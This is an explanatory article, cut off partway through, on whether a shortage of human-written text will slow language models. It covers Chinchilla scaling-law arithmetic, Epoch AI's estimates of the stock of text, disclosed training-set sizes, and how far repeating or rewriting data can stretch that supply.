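# Will limited data slow language models, and could amplification or debate overcome the limit?

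## What does it mean for a language model to be limited by data?

A language model is a computer program that reads the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, and *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts it at about 0.8 of an English word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, whose abilities come mostly from text that people wrote. Data limits a model when a larger network or more computing power no longer helps much because its developers lack suitable training material.

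### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage. Developers start with a network whose parameters (its adjustable numbers) are random. They run it on passages of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. The usual measure of error is the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

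A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response. The objective is still to predict the next token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists typical quantities in a table of *training tokens per parameter*. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens before using demonstrations and reinforcement learning. Meta's demonstrations for Llama 3.3 included over 25 million synthetic (model-generated) examples.

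In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries outputs, each output gets a score called the reward, and training shifts the model towards outputs that score higher. The model has no example answer to copy. The main versions of RL differ in where the reward comes from. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and use its predictions as the reward. In RL from AI feedback (RLAIF), another model judges the answers, usually guided by written principles. In RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer against a known result or runs a test on it, which suits mathematics and programming much better than fields such as legal advice.

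"Data" covers more than text. Pretraining needs trillions of tokens of text, demonstrations need people who can do the task, human feedback needs people who can tell good answers from bad ones, and RLVR needs problems whose answers a program can check. Data can be short at one stage but not at others. The relation between data and performance has been measured best for pretraining.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

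A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data in its training. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A, B, a and b are positive constants that come out of the fit. The three terms mean the following:

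- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. Human text is partly unpredictable, and no model can know which dish a stranger is about to say he had for lunch.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a network of finite size. Even with ideal training, N parameters can capture only so much of the structure of language.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a finite sample of text, in a finite number of steps.

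In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and found that the original constants were wrong because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives E = 1.817, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366. The table below uses these values to show what happens when a developer enlarges a model without finding more text. The first row is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their prediction, and the other rows are calculated from the corrected formula.

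| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10 | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.9290 |
| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 0.0164 | 0.0752 | 1.9088 |
| Unlimited | 1.4 trillion | Unlimited | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.8924 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

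With the text held at 1.4 trillion tokens, the first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.045 and the second by 0.020. All further increases together can lower it by at most another 0.016. The data term does not depend on N, so nearly half of Chinchilla's loss above E remains however large the model is. In the last row, the same hundredfold increase in compute is used to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. Its loss is lower than that of an infinitely large model trained on the original text.

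The decimals are not very reliable, because the standard error on B is 1,293 and the larger models in the table are far outside the range of the fit. But the flattening also appears in experiments. Hashimoto's slides *Back to the future* describe how a Stanford group fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and increased the model size and the number of passes over the text. With the standard method, making models larger than about 600 million parameters didn't help, because they overfitted, fitting the training passages at the expense of predicting new text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), from the same project, reports that making the penalty on large parameter values up to 30 times stronger than usual fixed this. The loss then kept falling as models grew, but towards a floor of about 3.43, much as the formula predicts.

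Some evidence suggests that simple addition also understates the problem. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted several versions of the law to models of 60 to 271 million parameters. Adding the two terms left an error about three times larger than using a version in which the bigger term dominates. If the data term is twice as large as the model-size term, an infinitely large model would remove a third of their combined loss under simple addition, but only about 2% under the best-fitting version. These models were small, so the exact figure may not hold for large ones, but it suggests that a developer short of text gains even less from increasing model size than the table implies.

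### How much text a given amount of compute needs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a detailed count and found them within 10% of each other.

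A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. The best split is where a 1% increase in either would lower the loss by the same amount, or a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. For Chinchilla, the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275 under the corrected constants, so it was close to the optimum. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) includes the general derivation, which shows that when a and b are about equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes as compute grows. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter.

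If D = 20N, then C = 6ND = 120N², so N and D both grow with the square root of compute. With a hundred times the compute, a model therefore needs ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' projections follow the same pattern. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP and 20.2 billion tokens, and one with 10 billion parameters needs 1.23 × 10^22 FLOP and 205 billion tokens.

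This was much more text than developers had planned for. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a tenfold increase in compute go mostly into making the model larger, with only 1.8 times the tokens. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in compute needs only about three times the tokens. Many of the large models that followed were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens whatever their size, including Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

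Kim, Kotha and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year while the text on the web grows by 3%. Under the square-root rule, four times the compute needs twice the text. This gap can be harmless while unused text remains, but estimates of how much is left differ widely.

The figure of 20 is a historical rule of thumb that most developers no longer follow. It has held up as an answer to the question Hoffmann and colleagues asked, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a replication and a test of its robustness. The figure is not universal, though, and Besiroglu and colleagues note one study in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality text. More importantly, the rule minimises only the cost of training. A company that will run a model for millions of users also cares about the cost of running it. Small models are cheaper to run,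 so developers train them on more text than the rule suggests, a practice they call overtraining.

Overtraining has become normal. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 models. The median was 1,040 training tokens per parameter, counting repeated text, for conventional models with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that among models anyone can download, the ratio of training data to active parameters (those used for each token) had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models were at about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

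Text is plentiful for small models, even at these ratios. But a model with 1 trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens at the old ratio and 1,040 trillion at the median for small models, about twice what Villalobos and colleagues estimate the whole indexed web contains. They observe that models near the compute frontier tend to be less overtrained, mainly because of the cost. Overtraining also brings any shortage closer, because raising the ratio of tokens to parameters fivefold at the same compute takes about 2.2 times as much text.

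### Quantity, quality and coverage

The D in the formula counts only the number of tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ in duplication, difficulty and range of subjects, and the formula has no term for these differences. Quality is also hard to define. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition that they call vague, under which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it produces a better model, so a developer has to train a model to apply it.

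In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson separates three things people mean when they say AI is running out of data. He credits this more practical division to Herbie Bradley.

A developer is short of *quantity* when it needs more data of the same kind and standard as the data it already has. For example, it may have trained on all of Wikipedia and want another Wikipedia's worth of similar articles. The Chinchilla arithmetic describes this kind of shortage.

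A *quality* limit is a shortage of better examples of a skill that the data already contains. The web has plenty of mathematics, but far fewer careful, step-by-step expert solutions to difficult problems. Another trillion tokens of average homework help would increase D without adding such solutions.

A *coverage* shortage means that the training data contains no examples of a skill. Davidson's example is building a financial model in Excel. The data may include many finished spreadsheets but no record of the steps an analyst took to build one, such as false starts and checks.

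The distinction matters because fixing one shortage can leave the others unchanged. Filtering out bad pages raises average quality but reduces quantity. Repeating or rewriting documents provides more training text, but it is a poor way to teach a skill that none of the documents show. Paying analysts to record their screens would improve coverage, but it would cost too much per token for pretraining. If people are the only source of data, its quality is also limited to that of the best demonstrations an expert can give.

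Davidson thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of data already somewhat reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs. Progress could still be rapid if developers can improve their models by other means.

Where a shortage of data does limit language models, two proposals from AI safety research might relieve it. In iterated amplification, developers let a model work longer on a problem, or have many copies work on parts of it, then train the model to give the resulting answer directly. They then repeat the process with the improved model. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a judge, whose verdict determines their rewards. Both methods are meant to produce a better training signal than people can supply unaided, including on questions whose answers no program can check. Whether they do is an empirical question.

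Amplification or debate could work but come too late. RL on automatically checked tasks already needs far less human text, and if it produces equally capable models sooner and at lower cost, developers will have little commercial reason to use either method.

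## How much human-written text is left, and when would it run out?

Published estimates of the supply of human text range from about 10 trillion tokens to several quadrillion, mainly because researchers count different things. The most detailed estimate comes from Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, who published their paper in 2022 and substantially revised it in 2024. They now put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens. If trends continue, they expect developers to train a single model on that much text between 2026 and 2032.

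### Estimating the stock

The calculation begins with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. Villalobos and colleagues inferred the size of Google's index from its search results. They picked 100 words, from common to rare, and measured how often each occurs in a large sample of web text. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median estimate across the 100 words was also about 250 billion. The method is rough, because Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results for the same words as the programming interface they used.

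The estimate of 510 trillion tokens of raw text is based on the average length of a page in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with bytes converted into tokens.

Much of that text does little for a model, so the estimate has to be reduced to account for quality. In one 2023 experiment, researchers got their best results after cutting a sample of Common Crawl to about 10% of its size. Another group removed duplicates from Common Crawl and filtered it, which cut the data by around 30%, and the result beat hand-curated collections. Based on such results, Villalobos and colleagues are 95% certain that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance.

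The last step accounts for developers training on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues assume that this repetition can be worth up to 3 to 5 times as much text, based on experiments described in the next section.

| Step | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
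| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share good enough to use | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repetition | 3.9 times | 3 to 5 times |
| Effective stock | 300 trillion tokens | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion |

The 20% and the 3.9 are geometric midpoints of the published ranges. Multiplying 510 trillion by both gives 395 trillion, a little above the rounded figure of 300 trillion. Before repetition, the same midpoints leave about 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text. The range for the final figure is a 90% interval, and most of its width comes from uncertainty about the size of the index and the quality discount.

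### When one training run would use all of it

To forecast demand for training data, Villalobos and colleagues used about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, whose training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. They gave this trend half the weight in their forecast and gave the other half to a projection based on training compute, because compute cannot keep growing at its recent pace forever. Their median estimate is that training will use the full stock of human-written text in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

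By then they expect the stock to be about 4 × 10^14 tokens, and they estimate that training on all of it would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 4 × 10^14 / 20 = 2 × 10^13 parameters. Training it would take 6 × (2 × 10^13) × (4 × 10^14) = 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which rounds to their estimate.

The largest published estimate of any model's training compute is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The run that would exhaust the stock is 100 times larger. If compute for the largest models grows about 5 times a year, it would reach that level in log(100)/log(5) = 2.9 years, in the middle of 2028. At 4 times a year, it would take 3.3 years.

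This comparison treats all of Grok 4's compute as pretraining, but some of a model's compute goes to reinforcement learning, which uses little human text. If pretraining took only half of the total, the gap would be 200-fold and the date would be about five months later. If developers keep shifting compute towards reinforcement learning, the date would be later still.

The size of the stock matters more, because the compute needed to use it up grows with its square. Using up 100 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is about 1.1 years of growth in training compute beyond Grok 4. Using up 1,000 trillion would take 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 4 years of growth.

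Overtraining would use up the text sooner. With 5 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP to use all of it by 2027. With 100 times the ratio, they expected this by 2025. Their economic model suggests that such extreme overtraining could be profitable if demand for cheap, capable models is strong enough. But no developer has disclosed a dataset close to 300 trillion tokens.

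### Why the 2022 forecast was earlier

The first version of this work, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), projected a much earlier date. It estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026, with medians of early and mid-2024 from its two methods, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The earlier estimate assumed that good training data was roughly half web pages and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which limited the supply to about 10 trillion tokens. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated collections, and because web pages are far more abundant, this raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text raised it by another 2 to 5 times. Together, the two changes raise the estimate from 10 trillion to between 100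 and 250 trillion tokens, most of the way to the new figure.

The 2022 forecast was right about how fast datasets would grow, but it underestimated the supply of high-quality text. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's estimate of the entire supply. The new estimate could also be too low, since it depends on what developers currently know how to filter and reuse.

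Some sources still give figures much lower than 300 trillion tokens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and describes training datasets as approaching this limit. Several developers have trained models on three or four times as much, two of them before the report appeared, so the figure can be right only under a stricter definition of quality than those developers use.

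Neither version of the forecast gives a date for a slowdown in what models can do. In 2022, members of the Epoch AI team expected high-quality text to run out within about three years, but they gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. The 2024 paper includes a simple model of what happens if developers reach 300 trillion tokens and then keep adding parameters. They can still gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more compute with unlimited text, but they have to use 100 to 1,000 times more compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would sustain progress, at a falling rate, for another three to six years. They also think it likely that synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient training will make up for the shortage. Determining whether progress has actually slowed requires evidence about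 the models themselves.

### How much text developers say they use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the size of their training datasets secret, but many developers of open models publish it. The table below uses the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Meta's model card for *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026). The figures for two smaller open models come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

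| Model | Year | Training tokens | Relative to 300 trillion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 40 trillion | 13% | Meta |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 22 trillion | 7% | Meta |
| Arcee Trinity Large | 2026 | 17 trillion | 6% | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
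| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% | *Motif 3* |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 11.2 trillion | 4% | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | 6.1 trillion | 2% | *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* |

Some of these tokens are not human text. Llama 4's count includes images and video, Qwen3's includes synthetic text, and the mixture for Arcee Trinity Large includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Tokens also vary in length. Motif 3 uses tokens that can span several words, so its 12.5 trillion tokens would be over 15 trillion if they were of a more conventional kind.

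Based on these figures, claims that human text has already run out seem premature. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* cites Elon Musk's statement that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted" and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's reference to "peak data". Their claims may be closer to the truth for the best text.

Disclosed datasets are growing more slowly than they did. If they had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 86 trillion in 2026, but the largest 2026 count in the table is 33 trillion. This could mean that good text is getting hard to find, or that developers get better results by spending their money elsewhere.

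The largest datasets may be secret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, so pretraining it on 33 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13), or about 10^25 FLOP, which is about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer with Grok 4's compute and DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters would need about seven times as many tokens, or 240 trillion, which is most of the estimated stock. The developers of the largest models must therefore be using a lower ratio, spending much of their compute on something other than pretraining, or using far more data than anyone has disclosed.

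Developers are working hard to find more text. Alibaba's Qwen team extracted trillions of tokens from PDF-like documents using a model that can read images. *GLM-5* (2026) describes training a classifier to find useful knowledge in web pages of medium and low quality, and collecting newer copies of code-hosting sites, which increased the amount of distinct code by 28%.

### Private text, recordings and new writing

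The 300 trillion tokens do not include text behind logins. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of that text by taking the number of tokens on each of a few large platforms and dividing it by the platform's share of web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic imply about 3,000 trillion tokens across all such platforms, while Reddit's figures imply only 140 trillion. The researchers settled on an average of 760 trillion.

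Private messages add roughly another quadrillion tokens. Meta's apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the paper converts to 165 trillion tokens a year. That figure is probably too low, because the paper counts the average message in its sample, which had 5.66 words, as 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7 tokens, which gives nearly 260 trillion a year.

Even so, the authors calculate that all this private text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because datasets have been growing so fast. Pablo Villalobos told Nature in December 2024 that a tenfold increase in the stock would add around three years. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites estimates that the private web is 100 times the size of the public one. But that includes health and financial records, and much of it may be of little use for teaching a model language.

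Access is the bigger obstacle. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy, and competing companies hold the data, so no single developer could easily get all of it. But a company can use data from its own platforms. Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI assistant.

Transcripts of recordings are another possible source. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. If someone spoke throughout every video at 100 to 160 words a minute, transcripts of ten years of uploads would contain about 20 to 32 trillion tokens before filtering. That would be a useful addition to a dataset of 30 or 40 trillion tokens, but it is much less than the 510 trillion on the indexed web.

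Training on images and video themselves would provide more data. Villalobos and colleagues count each image or second of video as about 30 tokens of text, and estimate totals of 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video, though their stated assumptions for video give about 4,000 trillion. The value of 30 tokens is little more than a guess, and it is unclear how much training on video improves a model's language skills. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was more optimistic. He calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data through sight as a language model gets from 10 trillion tokens.

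New writing comes too slowly to help much. Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by between 0% and 10% a year. At 5%, a stock of 300 trillion tokens would gain 15 trillion a year, less than half of what DeepSeek used for one model. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

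Some online text is also now machine-generated. DeepSeek filters mass-produced, automatically generated text out of its web data because training on too much of it can make a model worse.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away, or write terms of use that forbid training AI on their pages. Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues studied these restrictions in three widely used datasets. According to Nature, they found that the share of tokens closed to crawlers in the best and most heavily used web sources rose from less than 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024.

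If developers lost a third of the entire stock, they would run out only about six months sooner at the historical rate of growth. The loss in quality could be more serious, because the restricted sites are some of the best on the web. Developers may already have copies of the older pages, and crawlers can ignore a site's refusal, so the restrictions matter most for recent text and for developers who follow the rules.

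Courts may decide how binding these refusals are. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and OpenAI has called the case "without merit". If developers have to pay for text, the largest companies can afford it, but Longpre expects academic researchers to suffer most.

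## How far can repeating or rewriting the same text go?

When new text becomes scarce, a developer can train on the documents it already has several times, or have a model rewrite them and train on both versions. In experiments with small models, the best of these methods get as much from a fixed body of text as ordinary training would get from several times as much text, but they use far more compute.

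### Repeating text

Developers of large language models used to train on each document only once. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters to measure how much repetition hurts performance. In one set of runs, they trained models of the same size on the same total number of tokens but varied how often the text was repeated. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens.

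They summarised the results in a formula for D', the amount of new text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

D' = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−k/15))]

U is the number of distinct tokens and k is the number of repeats after the first pass. The value 15 comes from the fit and means that each repeat is worth about a fifteenth less than the one before. Four passes (k = 3) are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. Villalobos and colleagues assumed a gain of 3 to 5 times in their estimate of the stock, which is roughly what this formula gives for four or five passes. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in Python code could double the effective amount of data, even for models tested only on ordinary language.

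The formula's main flaw is that it never predicts a rise in loss. Real models eventually overfit, and some of the 2023 models trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* notes that Muennighoff and colleagues left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the formula.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, treat overfitting as a separate cost. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and for up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law is the Chinchilla formula with one extra term:

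L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + k))^b + P × k × N/U

Repeated tokens count fully towards the data term, but each repeat also adds a penalty. The penalty is larger for big models and for small bodies of text, and the fitted constant P sets its overall size. For a given model, the best number of passes is the point where one more would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the data term. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives

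(1 + k)^(1+b) = b × B × U^(1−b) / (P × N)

With b = 0.366, the corrected Chinchilla value, doubling the model's size lowers the best number of passes by about 40%. A more detailed version of the law, in which the penalty has four fitted constants and each extra pass does more damage than the last, fits even better.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the detailed version by training the model that each law picks out as best for a budget of 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which counts repeats as new text, leads to 700 million parameters and 10 passes. The 2023 formula leads to 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the new one to 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 passes. The three models reached perplexities of 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

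This reverses the earlier advice to train smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants that the 2023 paper borrowed from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among the 2023 paper's own single-pass runs. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants to those runs, the figure rose to 99% and the two analyses agreed.

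### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation means changing training so that a model is less likely to memorise the text. The most common form is weight decay, which penalises large parameter values. The Stanford group strengthened this penalty in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

The paper measures its gains by data efficiency, the number of times more text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. The standard method already makes a well-chosen number of passes over the text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition. With 200 million tokens, the best single model trained with strong weight decay had 1.4 billion parameters and a data efficiency of 2.09. Extrapolating to an infinitely large model gives 2.29.

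Ensembles did better. An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each model is trained separately on the same text, from a different random start and with the documents in a different order. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each had a data efficiency of 3.75, and the estimated limit for infinitely many, infinitely large models is 5.17. The gains were similar for datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens, but DeepSeek used about 20,000 times as much text for its V4 model.

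Running several models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but distillation can avoid most of it. The Stanford group had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the human text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over a single model.

The paper also reports a data efficiency of 17.5 for further training on mathematical text, where an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model trained on 73 billion. The comparison favors the ensemble because it used smaller batches, while the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Smaller batches alone raised the average score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

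Lovelace and colleagues' law helps explain why strong weight decay works. Weight decay ten times stronger than usual cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. It also raised the loss of models that saw each document only once, so it is worth using only when a developer repeats text many times. With 250 million distinct tokens and 10^19 FLOP, the best model under strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 under the usual setting.

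In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added another form of regularisation. Their models train on each passage twice, once as written and once with some tokens hidden at random, and have to predict the next token both times. Hiding tokens makes it harder for a model to rely on memorised details of a passage. The method improved models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that already had strong weight decay, and the researchers estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Its most striking benchmark result, a rise from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, is weak evidence because the model without masking did worse than guessing.

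Xu and colleagues also tested diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting text from left to right. Earlier studies had found that these models outperform ordinary ones when text is scarce. Xu and colleagues found the same with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48, so most of the reported advantage came from comparing diffusion models with poorly regularised ordinary models.

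All of these methods use extra compute to make up for limited text. Training a model with 1.4 billion parameters for eight passes over 200 million tokens takes 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (1.6 × 10^9) = 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1,100 times the compute that the Chinchilla rule prescribes for the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that reaching the lowest loss on 100 million tokens took about 7,000 times the compute that the rule prescribes.

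Time may be a tighter limit than the number of chips. Each training step adjusts the parameters using one batch of text, and it can't begin until the previous step has finished. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size strongly affects how much models gain from repeated text, and that the best runs can need an impractical number of steps. The paper cautions that its conclusions may change for mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

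### Rewriting text

A developer makes a rewrite by giving a model a human-written document and asking for a new version, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. The new wording gives the model being trained another way to learn the same content and makes memorising particular sentences less useful.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite each document in a 200-million-token set of web text up to 32 times. They then trained 300-million-parameter models on the human and rewritten text together. The loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, a data efficiency of 1.48, but it had almost stopped improving by the 32nd rewrite. Joining all the versions of a document into one long document raised the data efficiency to 1.64, and inserting model-written reasoning between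 the parts of the original raised it to 1.80. However, Meta trained Llama on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that the original documents didn't contain.

The most detailed study so far is by Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They fitted a law that includes R, the share of training tokens that are rewrites:

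L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the familiar ones for model size and amount of data. The other two are new:

- E(R) = E0 − c1 × log(1 − (1 − p1)R) − c2 × log(p2 + (1 − p2)R) replaces the fixed minimum loss E. The c1 part grows as rewrites crowd out human text. The c2 part shrinks as rewrites supply useful material that is rare in the human text. The best share is often somewhere in between. E0, c1, c2, p1 and p2 are fitted constants.
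- F(R, D, T) = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1) is a penalty for repetition adapted from Lovelace and colleagues, where T is the number of distinct human tokens and P and s are fitted. The number of passes over the human text is (1 − R)D/T, and the penalty is zero if this is 1 or less. Adding rewrites lowers the number of passes needed to reach a given total D.

Rewriting also costs compute. If the rewriter has N_r parameters, the total is approximately

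C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

The 4 is the sum of two operations per parameter for each token the rewriter reads and two for each token it writes, assuming that a rewrite is as long as the original. Dividing the second term by the first shows that rewriting increases training compute by a fraction (2/3) × R × N_r/N. With a rewriter as large as the new model and a 32% share, the increase is (2/3) × 0.32 = 21%. A small rewriter adds much less. The largest model in the study had 22 billion parameters and its rewriter had 1.7 billion, so the formula gives an increase of under 2%.

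#### When human text is plentiful

Roberts and colleagues first studied the case where a developer has more human text than it can use. They rewrote text with SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model trained on 11 trillion tokens, and measured loss on Paloma, a collection of text from 16 sources. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to a predicted 32% at 10^22 FLOP. To test the prediction, they trained four models at 10^22 FLOP with shares of 0%, 32%, 50% and 100%. The model with 32% had the lowest loss. Its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction, even though it used 33 times as much compute as any run used to make that prediction.

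This model had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. A model trained partly on rewrites can therefore surpass the model that wrote them on some sources, but the rewrites explain only part of this result. A model trained on human text alone already beat the rewriter on six of those ten sources. On the other four, the model trained partly on rewrites was ahead by only 0.002 to 0.008 bits per byte. Across all 16 sources, the rewriter still had a slightly lower average loss, at 0.972 against 0.983.

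Rewrites helped much more in mathematics and programming, where the best share of rewrites in the training data eventually reached 100%. Training only on rewrites cut the loss on code from 1.04 to 0.53 bits per byte. Roberts and colleagues point out that SmolLM2's training data included better mathematics and code than the human text they used, so the rewrites passed on some of what SmolLM2 had learned from other people's writing.

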